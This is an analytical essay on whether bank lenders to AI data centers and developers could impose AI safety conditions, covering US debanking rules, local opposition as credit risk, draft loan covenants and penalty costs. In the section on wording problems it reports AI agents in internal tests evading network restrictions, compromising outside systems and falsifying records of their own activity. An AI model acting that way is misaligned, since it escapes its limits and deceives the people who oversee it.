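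Adopting a shared standard does not remove the political risk. Lawmakers accused the alliance's members of breaking antitrust law even though it let each bank choose its own clients. Four of the six US banks had already left the Equator Principles, a shared lending standard.

### US rules on refusing customers

A bank that acts alone largely avoids the antitrust problem, but US regulators may accuse it of "debanking", or denying service for political reasons. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14331—Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* in August 2025. It covers lenders that refuse customers or give them worse loan terms because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business that the lender "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons". A safety condition could therefore raise the same problem as a refusal.

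The order directs regulators to review banks' policies and penalize any banks that have broken existing law. It gives borrowers no new right to sue. The law firm Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025) points out that no act of Congress outlaws everything the order describes, and that banks may still refuse a customer because of genuine credit risk.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation followed with a joint rule that took effect on June 9, 2026. The agencies may no longer criticize a bank for harming its reputation, or press it to drop a customer over lawful but politically unpopular business. They explained in the Federal Register (2026) that the rule limits only their own conduct, not banks' choice of customers. They may still act on credit risk and operational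 risk, including cybersecurity. An examiner could therefore ask whether a stolen model would leave a borrower unable to repay, but could not urge a bank to avoid AI developers on the grounds that the public dislikes them.

The OCC's review of the nine largest national banks is more worrying for a bank that wants a safety condition. In its preliminary findings, the OCC (2025) objected to restrictions including limits on lending for Arctic oil and coal. It also objected to a bank working with gun makers and retailers only if they followed what the bank considered "best practices" for selling firearms. An AI safety condition would have much the same form. The OCC even counted extra internal reviews and approvals as restrictions when banks applied them to whole industries.

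In October 2026 the OCC concluded that all nine of the largest national banks had used debanking policies, and said it would consider further rule changes, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). Experts saw political motives in the report, according to Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026). A bank can still be harmed without losing in court, because the OCC considers debanking when it decides on some license applications and when it rates banks' service to local communities.

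These rules would probably let a bank refuse an AI borrower on safety grounds if it could show how the danger threatened repayment. It could point out that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, or that thieves who copied a model could destroy much of its commercial value. A bank that refused because it considered frontier AI harmful to society would be much more likely to break the rules.

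The bank would also face less legal risk if it judged each developer on that developer's test results. The order calls for individualized decisions, and Covington notes that a Florida rule goes further by requiring banks to use factors unique to each customer. A ban on lending to all frontier developers would be hard to defend under that rule.

### How many banks an AI agreement would need

Far fewer banks are important in AI lending than belonged to the alliance. JPMorgan, MUFG and Morgan Stanley led or arranged the Texas and Wisconsin loans, CoreWeave's May and August loans, Meta's Louisiana bonds and the financing of Anthropic's chips. These deals totaled more than $105 billion. Other banks also arrange AI deals, so these three could not control the market, but perhaps a dozen banks could cover most of the largest bank loans.

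That would make an agreement easier to reach but legally riskier, because a few banks that arrange most of the lending could seriously harm a company they refused. It would be legally safer for a single arranger to act alone. MUFG, for example, helped lead three of these deals and could have proposed a safety condition in each one. If the borrower had agreed, the condition would have covered every bank that joined the loan.

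The borrower could choose another arranger or turn to private credit. At a premium of two percentage points, replacing all $38 billion of the debt for Texas and Wisconsin would add $760 million a year in interest. Borrowers might pay that to avoid a limit on how they or their tenants train models, but they would be unlikely to pay it to avoid a reporting requirement.

Private lenders can also handle deals nearly this large, as the financing of Anthropic's chips showed. But that deal relied on Broadcom's guarantee, and private lenders could not easily replace every bank at once. The Texas and Wisconsin debt alone would have added almost a fifth to the private loans that AI companies had outstanding before the 2026 boom.

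A bank that gives a funding line to a privately financed vehicle could ask for a safety condition there too, but only while the vehicle still needed the bank's money.

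## Local opposition and government action as credit risks

A US bank that wants a safety condition has a stronger legal position if it can show how an unsafe model would threaten repayment. By August 2026, banks were similarly considering local opposition to data centers as a repayment risk in loan decisions. They needed no ethical standard to do so, because a project that its neighbors can stop may never earn the rent that repays the debt.

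### What bankers told Reuters

Senior bankers told Reuters they were examining community concerns when assessing project loans and leaning toward states more welcoming to data centers, according to Idaho Business Review's *US banks scrutinize data center financing amid community opposition* (2026). Karen Fang, who heads infrastructure and sustainable finance at Bank of America, said she looks mainly at a project's credit quality and its readiness, meaning permits, approvals and the support of nearby residents.

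*Data Center Backlash Fogs Finance Picture For New Projects* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that many lenders now hold back money until they have more assurance that the developer can overcome local obstacles. A couple of years earlier, lenders mostly asked whether the developer controlled its site and could get enough power. Ammad Waheed, a real estate lawyer at Norton Rose Fulbright, told Goldberg that opposition had become a risk to completing projects and "therefore it's a credit risk".

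Crosman reported that opposition was changing how the largest lenders manage risk without slowing them down. A senior banker at a foreign lender told Reuters that investors were getting comfortable pricing the risk of cancellation because they expect demand for computing to stay high.

Favoring states that welcome data centers offers lenders only limited protection, because a state's attitude can change before a loan is repaid. Texas is a center of the industry, but in August its governor ordered an audit of every data center project waiting for a grid connection. Developers must disclose their water use, ownership and effects on the community, among other things. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’* that analysts at Morgan Stanley, which also arranges AI debt, expected the audit to disrupt schedules more than demand.

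### How many projects face opposition

The figure Reuters used comes from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

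In a separate count of cancellations only, the firm Relae found that community pushback ended 16 projects worth $64 billion in the third quarter, up from seven projects a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

These totals measure planned investment, not loans, so they overstate what lenders had at risk. Some of the projects never had a lender. A source told Reuters, for example, that QTS did not approach banks about its Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia, which it has since abandoned. Data Center Watch's headline figures also count delayed projects together with those that stopped for good.

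The counts also don't show whether opposition changed the terms of any loan. Reuters named several contested projects and the banks involved, but did not identify any bank that had charged more for a loan or refused one because of protests.

### Maine's moratorium

In spring 2026, Maine's legislature passed LD 307. The bill would have stopped state and local agencies from accepting applications for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026). Governor Janet Mills agreed that a pause was appropriate, but she vetoed the bill on April 24, and the veto stood. She objected that the bill made no exception for a $550 million data center planned at a closed paper mill in Jay.

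The Jay project had the support of the governor, the town and the county, and its owner said it could use an existing substation. But Sentinel Data Centers, which was going to run it, pulled out in June, according to NHPR's *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill* (2026). Tony McDonald, a partner in the company that owns the mill, blamed the publicity, which he said had unsettled the customers Sentinel was asking to commit for 2028, according to Bruns, in *Maine*.

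McDonald had an interest in blaming his opponents, and the town manager said only that Sentinel did not intend to go ahead "at this point". But if McDonald was right, the threat of a ban did much of the damage that a ban would have done, because without customers the project had no contracts for a bank to lend against.

The owner applied for new permits in November. The next day, Governor-elect Hannah Pingree said Jay shouldn't be a data center "testing ground" (Valigra, 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*). Baxtel's trade directory entry, *Sentinel*, lists Sentinel as part of the revived plan.

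A state senator has also resubmitted the moratorium with the same end date. It could take effect immediately if two-thirds of both chambers support it (Butts, 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*). At least eight Maine towns adopted their own restrictions in November.

After her veto, Mills created an advisory council, which in early December recommended rules that would remove several incentives developers often seek (Shepherd, 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*). The council's final report is due by January 29, 2027. A bank considering the Jay project now would have good reason to wait for the legislature's vote.

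New York has passed a moratorium on large data centers, according to Goldberg. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that state and local governments are increasingly acting before anyone proposes a specific project. In those places, a developer can't avoid restrictions just by winning over the neighbors of its chosen site.

### From protest to loan terms

A protest costs a lender money only if it delays the project or drives away the tenant. In Saline Township, Michigan, construction of a $16 billion campus designed for Oracle began weeks after residents voted against it (Lichtenberg, 2026). Bank of America is helping to arrange the financing. Local officials often decide whether a project goes ahead. Formal denials and zoning bans by local governments caused 11 of the 16 cancellations Relae counted, and developers withdrew the other five projects.

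If a government halts construction, idle workers, stored equipment and longer insurance cover all add costs, on top of the extra interest and delayed rent. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) advises companies to check how their contracts divide those costs.

A lender can respond by charging more or by waiting for permits. Suppose a bank commits $700 million and sees a 4% chance that a new ban will stop the project after it has paid out half. If it could recover only 60% of that $350 million, it would lose $140 million, so its expected loss is $5.6 million. It could charge the borrower that much extra. It could also refuse to pay out anything until the final permits arrive. If that cut the chance of a ban to 1%, its expected loss would fall to $1.4 million, and the developer would bear the cost of waiting. (All these figures are illustrative.)

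Lenders already routinely require permits. The data center operator CyrusOne has a $9.7 billion credit facility, and part of it can pay for new construction only if all permits and leases are in place, a source told Reuters. Public opposition can therefore block a draw by keeping a council from issuing a permit, even if the loan agreement doesn't mention opposition.

Community support is harder to put in a contract. Fang looks for it before lending, but none of the bankers Reuters quoted described a covenant requiring the borrower to keep it. Banks also have a financial reason to care whether residents can delay a project, which is different from whether the residents' complaints are justified. A bank that avoids places with strong opposition may help move the noise and water use to a community less able to object.

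### Could AI safety become a credit risk too?

Goldberg lists the rise of AI in general among the causes of local opposition, along with electricity bills and environmental harm. Morgan Stanley's analysts distinguish complaints that a developer can address through a project's design, such as water use, from "societal objections" that it can't. A landlord can do little to reassure people who fear AI, but a tenant that develops its own models could do more, for example by publishing the results of outside safety tests. A lender worried about opposition might therefore have some reason to ask for them.

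A safety problem could also threaten repayment more directly by interrupting an AI developer's income. Three events in 2026 show how this might happen.

On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A longer withdrawal could have threatened Anthropic's ability to pay rent on the XPV chips and to make its future payments for the Fluidstack sites.

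But this one lasted 19 days and did not visibly damage Anthropic's ability to pay. The company made an operating profit that quarter, and its revenue grew about 144% from the previous quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026).

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A long delay could affect OpenAI's payments to Oracle and CoreWeave. The banks that financed the Texas and Wisconsin sites are better protected because Oracle itself owes the rent. CoreWeave's lenders are more exposed because CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion specifically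 to buy equipment for OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay was short.

The lawsuit could have the widest effect. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

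If the plaintiffs won, the companies might still sell access to existing models, but they would need far fewer chips for training. Anthropic would still owe its rent, while Meta could decline to renew its Louisiana leases and might then owe compensation under its guarantee. The suit also names Google, which promised to cover missed payments on Fluidstack's leases for Anthropic, so one ruling could hurt both Anthropic and Google. Google has other large businesses and could probably still pay.

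The August Reuters account and the one from early November did not list the conduct of AI developers among lenders' concerns. Both appeared after the June withdrawal, and the November account also appeared after OpenAI shelved its model, but both came before the lawsuit. The only federal action Morgan Stanley discussed in its August analysis was a national moratorium on data centers, which the bank did not expect.

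| | Local opposition | AI safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the work | Local and state governments | The federal government, a court or the developer |
| What stops | Construction at one site | Release or training of a model, possibly at many sites |
| When it matters most to lenders | Before and during construction | After the tenant starts paying |
| Effect on rent | It may never start | The tenant usually still owes it |
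| Evidence a lender can request | A permit | No equivalent that lenders commonly use |

### Why the financial motive may be too weak

Fixed rent and backstops already protect many data center lenders if a developer can't sell a model.

Suppose a lender has $1 billion outstanding and sees a 2% chance each year that a safety problem will interrupt a developer's income. If every interruption stopped the rent and cost the lender half the outstanding debt, the expected loss would be $10 million a year. But suppose the developer can keep paying from its savings nine times out of ten, and a guarantor covers the lender in nine out of ten of the remaining cases. The expected loss then falls to $100,000 a year, which might be less than the cost of negotiating a safety condition and checking that the developer complies.

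Those probabilities are invented, but they show how much the protections matter. The protections could fail if the same event also weakened the guarantor. If the guarantor could then pay in only half of those cases, the expected loss would rise to $500,000.

Some lenders have less protection, including XPV's B investors and CoreWeave's August lenders, whose loan runs longer than CoreWeave's customer contracts. If a court order or a serious accident reduced demand for AI computing across the industry, CoreWeave could lose those customers while the resale value of its chips fell. Meta's Louisiana bondholders rely on Meta's guarantee and are exposed to changes in AI policy until 2049.

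Lenders might also discourage caution. A developer that delays a model for safety reasons loses income immediately, while the accident it may have prevented is uncertain and might have harmed strangers rather than lenders. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. A lender could see that as a sign of good management, or it could see a threat to growth and charge a careful developer more than a careless one.

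The financial argument therefore supports some safety conditions better than others. Protecting a model from theft preserves its commercial value and doesn't interrupt sales. Outside testing might reveal a problem before the government forces a withdrawal, though it is unclear whether more testing would have prevented the June withdrawal. A duty to pause training is much harder to justify to a lender because it could reduce the income that repays the debt.

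Government policy could strengthen the financial motive. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. If developers regularly needed official clearance to sell new models, lenders could ask about it much as they now ask about building permits. For now, lenders would struggle to assess developers' answers. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

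## A safety condition for an AI loan, drafted and tested

No published proposal appears to set out AI safety terms for an infrastructure loan. A few come close, and lawyers have begun telling lenders to ask borrowers about AI, though for financial reasons.

### The nearest proposals

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, come nearest. They want each frontier developer to host an outside supervisor with the power to stop certain actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting AI agents work outside a test environment. They argue that funds, insurers, cloud providers and customers should make this supervision a condition of "money, cover, and compute", but they do not draft loan terms. Three of the four authors also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

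Other writers have looked at different financial channels. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) discusses insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues for using catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens, to push developers toward tougher standards. A forum post, *We Don't Need Better Grant Officers; We Need Better Gates*, suggests funding that stops automatically when secure hardware detects a breach.

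Most advice on data center debt has aims other than AI safety. The AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* seeks to protect pension funds from losses, and one of its options is to make the funds sell securities that depend on data centers. ProSight's *What lenders need to underwrite in AI data centers* tells lenders to consider permits, the power grid, water, local opposition and how quickly the equipment will go out of date.

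The closest real case involves a supplier, not a lender. When SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to rent its Colossus data center to Anthropic, Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, points out that the press release did not mention this right and that the contract may not include it.

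SpaceX may not need this condition, because either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share-sale filing as reported in The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. Musk's version would also be a poor model for a loan. It contains no test of harm, and it leaves the decision to a company that develops competing models and could use the chips itself.

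### What lawyers tell lenders

In March 2026 the law firm Goulston & Storrs published advice for lenders whose borrowers develop AI or depend heavily on it. *Lenders Beware* (National Law Review, 2026) says lenders may consider covenants that require "reasonable AI governance frameworks", internal controls and risk management policies. They may also ask borrowers to report material model failures, significant data incidents, regulators' inquiries and AI-related lawsuits. Lenders could also require a borrower to state at signing that it knows of no misuse of its models.

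These are ordinary loan terms applied to a new subject, which suggests that a safety condition would not need new legal mechanisms. But the firm is concerned with the borrower's value and ability to repay, and it describes the governance covenants partly as an early warning of disruption or damage to the borrower's reputation. It does not expect such terms to become standard across the market soon.

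A loan term strict enough to protect repayment can still be far too weak to prevent a catastrophe. As an analysis in Lawfare explains, a company's liability is in effect capped at what it can pay, and victims absorb the rest. If an accident did $500 billion of harm and the developer could pay only $150 billion, the victims would lose $350 billion. The investors in Anthropic's leased chips could lose at most the $34.5 billion they lent, and Broadcom's guarantee would cover most of that.

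### Four draft terms

The terms below are illustrations, not legal drafting. They assume a deal like the one for Anthropic's chips, in which an SPV borrows the money and leases the chips to the developer. For each term, the SPV promises the lenders to put the developer's duty in the lease, enforce it, and not waive it without their consent. The lease also lets the lenders' agent receive documents directly from the developer. If a neocloud stood between the SPV and the developer, the neocloud's contract with the developer would have to repeat the duty.

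**Incidents and reports.** "The developer will tell the lenders' agent within three business days of having reason to suspect a serious incident, and will give the agent each of its risk reports when the report is finished." A serious incident would include the theft of model weights, a model gaining unauthorized access to someone else's systems, and a government order to withdraw a model.

**Published framework.** "The developer will follow its published safety framework wherever it trains or runs frontier models, and will not weaken the framework while the debt is outstanding."

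**Evaluation before a draw.** "The SPV may draw money only if an independent evaluator has certified within the past 90 days that it has completed the agreed tests on the developer's newest frontier models and that the developer has answered the findings in writing."

**Security.** "The site operator will protect the building and equipment, and the developer will protect its model weights, to the standards listed in this agreement."

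| | Incidents and reports | Published framework | Evaluation before a draw | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | Developer; the SPV forwards anything it receives | Developer | SPV to the lenders; developer agrees to the tests | Site operator for the building, developer for the weights |
| What the lease adds | Developer notifies the SPV and the agent together | The duty covers all the developer's sites | Developer gives the evaluator access and keeps paying rent | Developer's security duty; a hosting contract covers the operator |
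| Evidence | Dated notice, then a full account within 30 days | Yearly certificate from a named executive | Evaluator's certificate | Yearly staged attack and access records |
| Verifier | Independent reviewer, who samples the logs | Same reviewer | Evaluator the lenders choose | Security firm the lenders choose |
| Time to fix a breach | Five business days; none for deliberate concealment | 60 days | Money stays available for 90 days | 30 days; one day to contain an intrusion |
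| Remedy | Rent and interest rise 0.10 points | Rise of 1 point | No draw; a 1-point rise once draws have ended | Draws stop, then a 1-point rise |

None of these breaches is an event of default. If one were, the lenders' main remedy would be to take the chips from a developer that was still paying, which they would be reluctant to do.

The lenders should not keep the extra interest either, because they would then profit from a breach and have less reason to end it. The SPV could instead hold the money in an account that pays for outside testing, and return the remainder when the developer fixes the problem. CoreWeave's lenders already use a similar account to hold back surplus cash.

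### Problems in the wording

The word "suspect" in the first term matters because it can make the duty to report start earlier. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A duty to report only confirmed serious incidents would have started about two months later than a duty to report suspected ones.

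Developers also need to look for incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had reached real organizations' systems. The first term could require such a search every quarter. The logs searched should come from a separate monitoring system, because the agents in OpenAI's tests falsified records of their own activity.

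Incident notices could also cause trouble for lenders that trade loans and shares, because a notice might contain information that could move a listed company's share price. They could avoid this by having the reviewer receive the full account while the agent learns only that an incident has occurred and whether the developer has contained it.

The second term relies on a framework that the developer writes itself. If breaking the framework costs money, the developer has a reason to make the next version vaguer. Freezing the framework at signing would cause a different problem, because tests written in 2026 may be useless for a model trained in 2029. A workable compromise would let the developer change the framework if the reviewer confirms that the new version is at least as protective overall.

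The evaluation term requires the developer to complete tests but not to pass them. Bankers can check whether a certificate exists, just as they check for a building permit. Requiring a pass mark would be stronger, but someone would have to decide what counts as passing for a model with abilities nobody has tested before. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers commit in advance to what a review must finish before the next big step. Developers could accept an uncertainty, but they would have to do so openly and in writing.

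The 90-day limit is based on how often the borrower draws on the loan. Sixteen draws in a little more than a year is one every three or four weeks, which is too often to run a new evaluation each time. One certificate would cover about four draws.

The agreement has to divide security duties between the site operator and the developer, because the operator can control who enters the building and touches the machines but cannot stop a developer's employee from copying weights over the network. The agreement should also say that disconnecting chips to contain an intrusion is not a default, and that rent continues while they are disconnected.

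### Who checks, and who pays them

In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company on the same terms as employees, and OpenAI committed to the same first step. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but consider it weaker than bank supervision. A bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for its pay, can move from asking questions to giving orders, and can stop the bank from doing something if necessary. They found no frontier developer that had said who outside the company could stop it from doing something.

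The evaluation term would give an evaluator a limited version of that power. The evaluator could not halt a training run, but could hold up about $2.2 billion by withholding a certificate. Because an evaluator could abuse this power, the developer would need a quick appeal, perhaps to a second expert who must decide within 15 business days.

The evaluator also needs to be independent of the developer. NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check software whose failure could endanger astronauts. Project lenders usually choose the technical consultant, and the borrower pays. This provides less independence than NASA's arrangement, but the borrower cannot dismiss a consultant for unwelcome findings. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer a fund that all the developers pay into.

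The cost would be small. A testing budget of $10 million a year (an illustrative figure) equals 0.03 percentage points of interest on $34.5 billion. The lenders could add that to the rate and pay the evaluator themselves.

### What the penalties would cost Anthropic

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion amounts to $68 billion a year, or about $185 million a day. The table compares this revenue with several possible penalties on the chip financing, assuming the SPV has drawn the full $34.5 billion and repaid none of it.

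| Action | Amount | Share of annual revenue | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the rate on all the debt by 0.10 points | $34.5 million a year | 0.05% | Under 5 hours |
| Raise it by 1 point | $345 million a year | 0.5% | About 2 days |
| Move the $24 billion A2 tranche from 5.75% to 8.5% | $660 million a year | 1% | Under 4 days |
| Hold back one average draw | $2.2 billion, delayed | 3.2% | 12 days |

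The A2 figure, the cost of paying the B tranche's rate, is the most that Broadcom's guarantee could be worth each year. If Broadcom had made its guarantee depend on a safety condition, Anthropic could have compared the cost of complying with the cost of losing the guarantee. Losing it would have cost at most the A2 figure each year, provided investors would still have lent the $24 billion without a guarantee.

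The amounts are larger relative to profits. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. An extra $660 million a year, or $165 million a quarter, would have increased that loss by 29%. The 0.10-point rise would have increased it by only about 1.5%, and the cost of that rise would shrink as the SPV repaid the debt. If repayments were even over five years, the rise would cost about $86 million in total.

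These figures apply only if the lease has a clause that passes the increase on to Anthropic. Without one, the SPV would have to pay it, and the SPV's owner, Apollo's Atlas SP, put in only $800 million of equity. A $660 million annual charge could use that up in less than 15 months, while Anthropic's rent stayed the same.

A held-back draw is harder to compare because nobody loses the $2.2 billion. The SPV cannot yet buy about a sixteenth of the chips. Anthropic could cover the gap with less than 2% of the $131 billion it had on hand in October, but it might still prefer to deliver a certificate. A smaller developer would find the gap harder to cover.

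### Can a small change in price alter conduct?

Sustainability-linked loans already tie interest rates to a borrower's conduct. In 2017, a group of banks led by ING gave the Dutch company Philips a €1 billion credit line whose rate depended on the company's sustainability score. In such loans, the rate falls if the borrower meets agreed targets and usually rises if it misses them. The adjustment is typically a few hundredths of a percentage point, so 0.10 points would be fairly generous.

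Philips could spend the borrowed money on anything, as is normal for these loans. That makes the format suitable for Anthropic's own credit line, where the borrower develops the models. But a borrower that cares only about money will meet a target only if doing so costs less than the interest-rate adjustment is worth. A change of 0.10 percentage points on a fully drawn $15 billion credit line is worth $15 million a year. That could cover the cost of better reporting, but not of delaying a major model by a month.

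Amiram and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They found that rates were 0.2 to 0.45 percentage points lower at banks that adopted the Equator Principles, a reduction that would be worth $69 million to $155 million a year on $34.5 billion. But those loans also came with covenants and more scrutiny from the bank, so the lower rates alone may not explain why borrowers' emissions scores improved. The study did not test rates that change when a borrower meets or misses a target.

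A formula from Tomei and colleagues helps explain why lenders might offer so little for safety:

Risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

Here E(X) is the return an investor expects, σ(X) is how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. Suppose a loan has an expected return of 6% and a σ of 2 points, and good safety reports would reduce σ to 1 point. An investor with a λ of 0.5 would value that reduction at 0.5 points of return. If λ falls to 0.1 in a boom, when investors worry less about risk, the same reduction is worth 0.1 points. Harm to outsiders does not enter the formula unless the investor has to pay for it.

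Small price changes are therefore more likely to persuade a developer to share information it already has than to give up something valuable. The same money might do more good if spent on testing. The $34.5 million a year from a 0.10-point increase would pay for 69 full-time evaluators, assuming each costs $500,000 a year.

### Bankers are not AI experts

A loan officer cannot tell whether a test of a model's hacking ability was any good. Tomei and colleagues accept that examining AI models takes specialized expertise, and they recommend standard disclosures that investors can compare across companies. These would help, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a safe result.

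Lenders face the same difficulty with dams and nuclear plants, and they hire outside consultants. Their own experience still seems to matter, since Amiram and colleagues found that rates fell more after banks adopted the Equator Principles when those banks had more expertise in project finance. Banks that regularly finance AI could build up similar knowledge, and the draft terms require little of them until then.

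Lenders' lack of interest in safety could be a bigger problem than their lack of skill, since guarantees protect many of them from loss. A writer for the Institute for Law & AI points out that an insurer covering a whole neighborhood gains more from fire safety than any single homeowner does, because a fire in one house can spread. Similarly, an investor that has lent against several developers' payments could lose money if an accident at one of them led the government to restrict them all. This gives the investor more reason than a single developer has to value industry-wide safety, though its interest is limited to the money it could lose.

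### Waivers and easy targets

Lenders can agree to ignore a breach, and those who only want their money back often will. Apollo and its partners had already passed about half of the $34.5 billion to other institutions when the deal closed, according to 董. Many holders of the debt have therefore had no dealings with Anthropic.

Supervisors with a public duty also hesitate to use their powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss regulator FINMA, which raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. They want a supervisor to record and publish every override, with a name and a reason.

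A loan could discourage waivers by making the remedy automatic, so that the rent rises on a set day unless the lenders vote to stop it. It could also require holders of 90% of the debt to approve a waiver. In the chip financing, the B investors, who have no guarantee from Broadcom, hold 13% and could then block a waiver. The senior investors might refuse to give them that veto, or demand that it apply only to deliberate concealment and serious security failures.

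Easy targets are harder to prevent, because the borrower and the lender can both benefit from a label that takes no effort to earn. ISS-Corporate's *Greening Data Centres Through Sustainable Finance* examined 67 sustainable bonds and loans linked to data centers and found no settled definition of a green data center. Most of the 12 frameworks it analyzed in detail relied on power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. Early frameworks often set the limit around 1.5, which allows half a unit of electricity for overhead for each unit the computers use. Technology has since made that limit much easier to meet, though some newer frameworks are stricter.

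AI tests could go out of date quickly. If every new model passes, the test no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones. The best safeguard is to let the evaluator update the tests every year under rules the parties agree on at signing. Developers would object to an open-ended duty, so the agreement could cap the time and cost of each evaluation without fixing its content.

### When a lender has too much control

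Lenders also worry about their own liability. In 1981 the Minnesota Supreme Court held Cargill, a grain company, responsible for the debts of a local grain business it had financed. Cargill had audited the business, repeatedly told it what to do and held a veto over important decisions. Lenders often have some of these powers, but the court found that together they gave Cargill control. If a lender could order a developer to stop training a model, victims of a later accident might argue that the lender controlled the developer and should pay.

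The draft terms let the lender withhold money but not run the company. Lenders cannot choose training methods, approve releases or give instructions to engineers. An independent evaluator issues the certificate, and the developer decides how to respond to its findings. Keeping lenders out of management is also a good reason not to make a lender the supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues want, with the authority to stop work directly.

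Under US law on contaminated land, a lender can monitor a borrower and enforce environmental terms without becoming liable for a cleanup, as long as it does not take over the borrower's environmental decisions. Congress could reduce lenders' worry about liability by writing a similar protection for AI safety terms. Until it does, cautious lenders may prefer to know less, since an incident report they ignored could become evidence against them.

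### Borrowers with other offers

A developer can reject a condition if another lender will provide the money without it. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) described lenders competing to fund data centers in December 2025. By August 2026, vehicles linked to Anthropic had raised $71 billion of chip-lease debt in 60 days, according to Forkast's *Anthropic SPVs stack 71 billion in chip lease debt in 60 days*. That is twice the size of the Apollo deal.

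This objection defeats any term that would cost the developer more than switching lenders. If another lender charged 0.25 percentage points more, Anthropic would pay about $86 million more a year on $34.5 billion. It might pay that to avoid a long pause in training, but not to avoid sending the lenders reports it already writes.

Lenders could also offer something in return. The forum post on better gates proposes faster access to larger tranches of capital for developers that accept its checks. A lender could similarly commit money for two rounds of chips instead of one if the developer agrees to outside evaluations. That would suit a developer that wants certainty about its chip supply, and it would keep the evaluation term in force longer because draws would continue during the second round.

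The balance may change when today's loans come due, since Fortune reported concerns that credit could be scarcer in three to five years.

### Moving the chips to a less careful developer

If Anthropic stopped paying, the SPV could sell the chips, and the reported terms don't require the buyer to use them carefully. If breaching a safety condition led to seizure, a developer with weaker safeguards could therefore end up with more than a gigawatt of computing power. The developer that lost the chips might also have to cut its safety work to save money.

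The draft terms avoid this outcome for a safety breach by leaving the chips where they are. An ordinary payment default could still cause it, so the loan should require any buyer or new tenant to accept the same four terms. That would reduce the number of buyers and probably the price. Suppose the chips would fetch $20 billion in an open sale and $18 billion with the restriction, and the SPV still owed the full debt. With the restriction, Broadcom would pay the senior investors $12 billion instead of $10 billion. The B investors would get nothing in either case.

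Broadcom would therefore have to agree to the restriction before the deal closed. It might refuse, because it could need the best possible price when its own business was suffering. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* warns that the guarantee is weakest in the conditions most likely to trigger it, because Broadcom's credit also depends on selling AI chips. One compromise would restrict sales for six months and then let the SPV sell to any lawful buyer. This would give careful buyers the first chance, though it would not guarantee a careful user.

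### Who could go first

Public lenders have a reason to care about harm that doesn't cost them money. UK Export Finance (UKEF), the British government's export credit agency, adopted the Equator Principles in 2016 and helps manage their steering committee, according to *UKEF's implementation of the Equator Principles* (2025). UKEF could ask for safety terms when it supports a data center, and US rules on debanking would not be a direct obstacle.

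But an export credit agency mainly supports projects that buy from its own country's companies, and the largest US campuses have found plenty of private money. The agency's government may also want more data centers quickly. A public lender could still try out the terms on a smaller project and publish what they cost, which private lenders seldom do.

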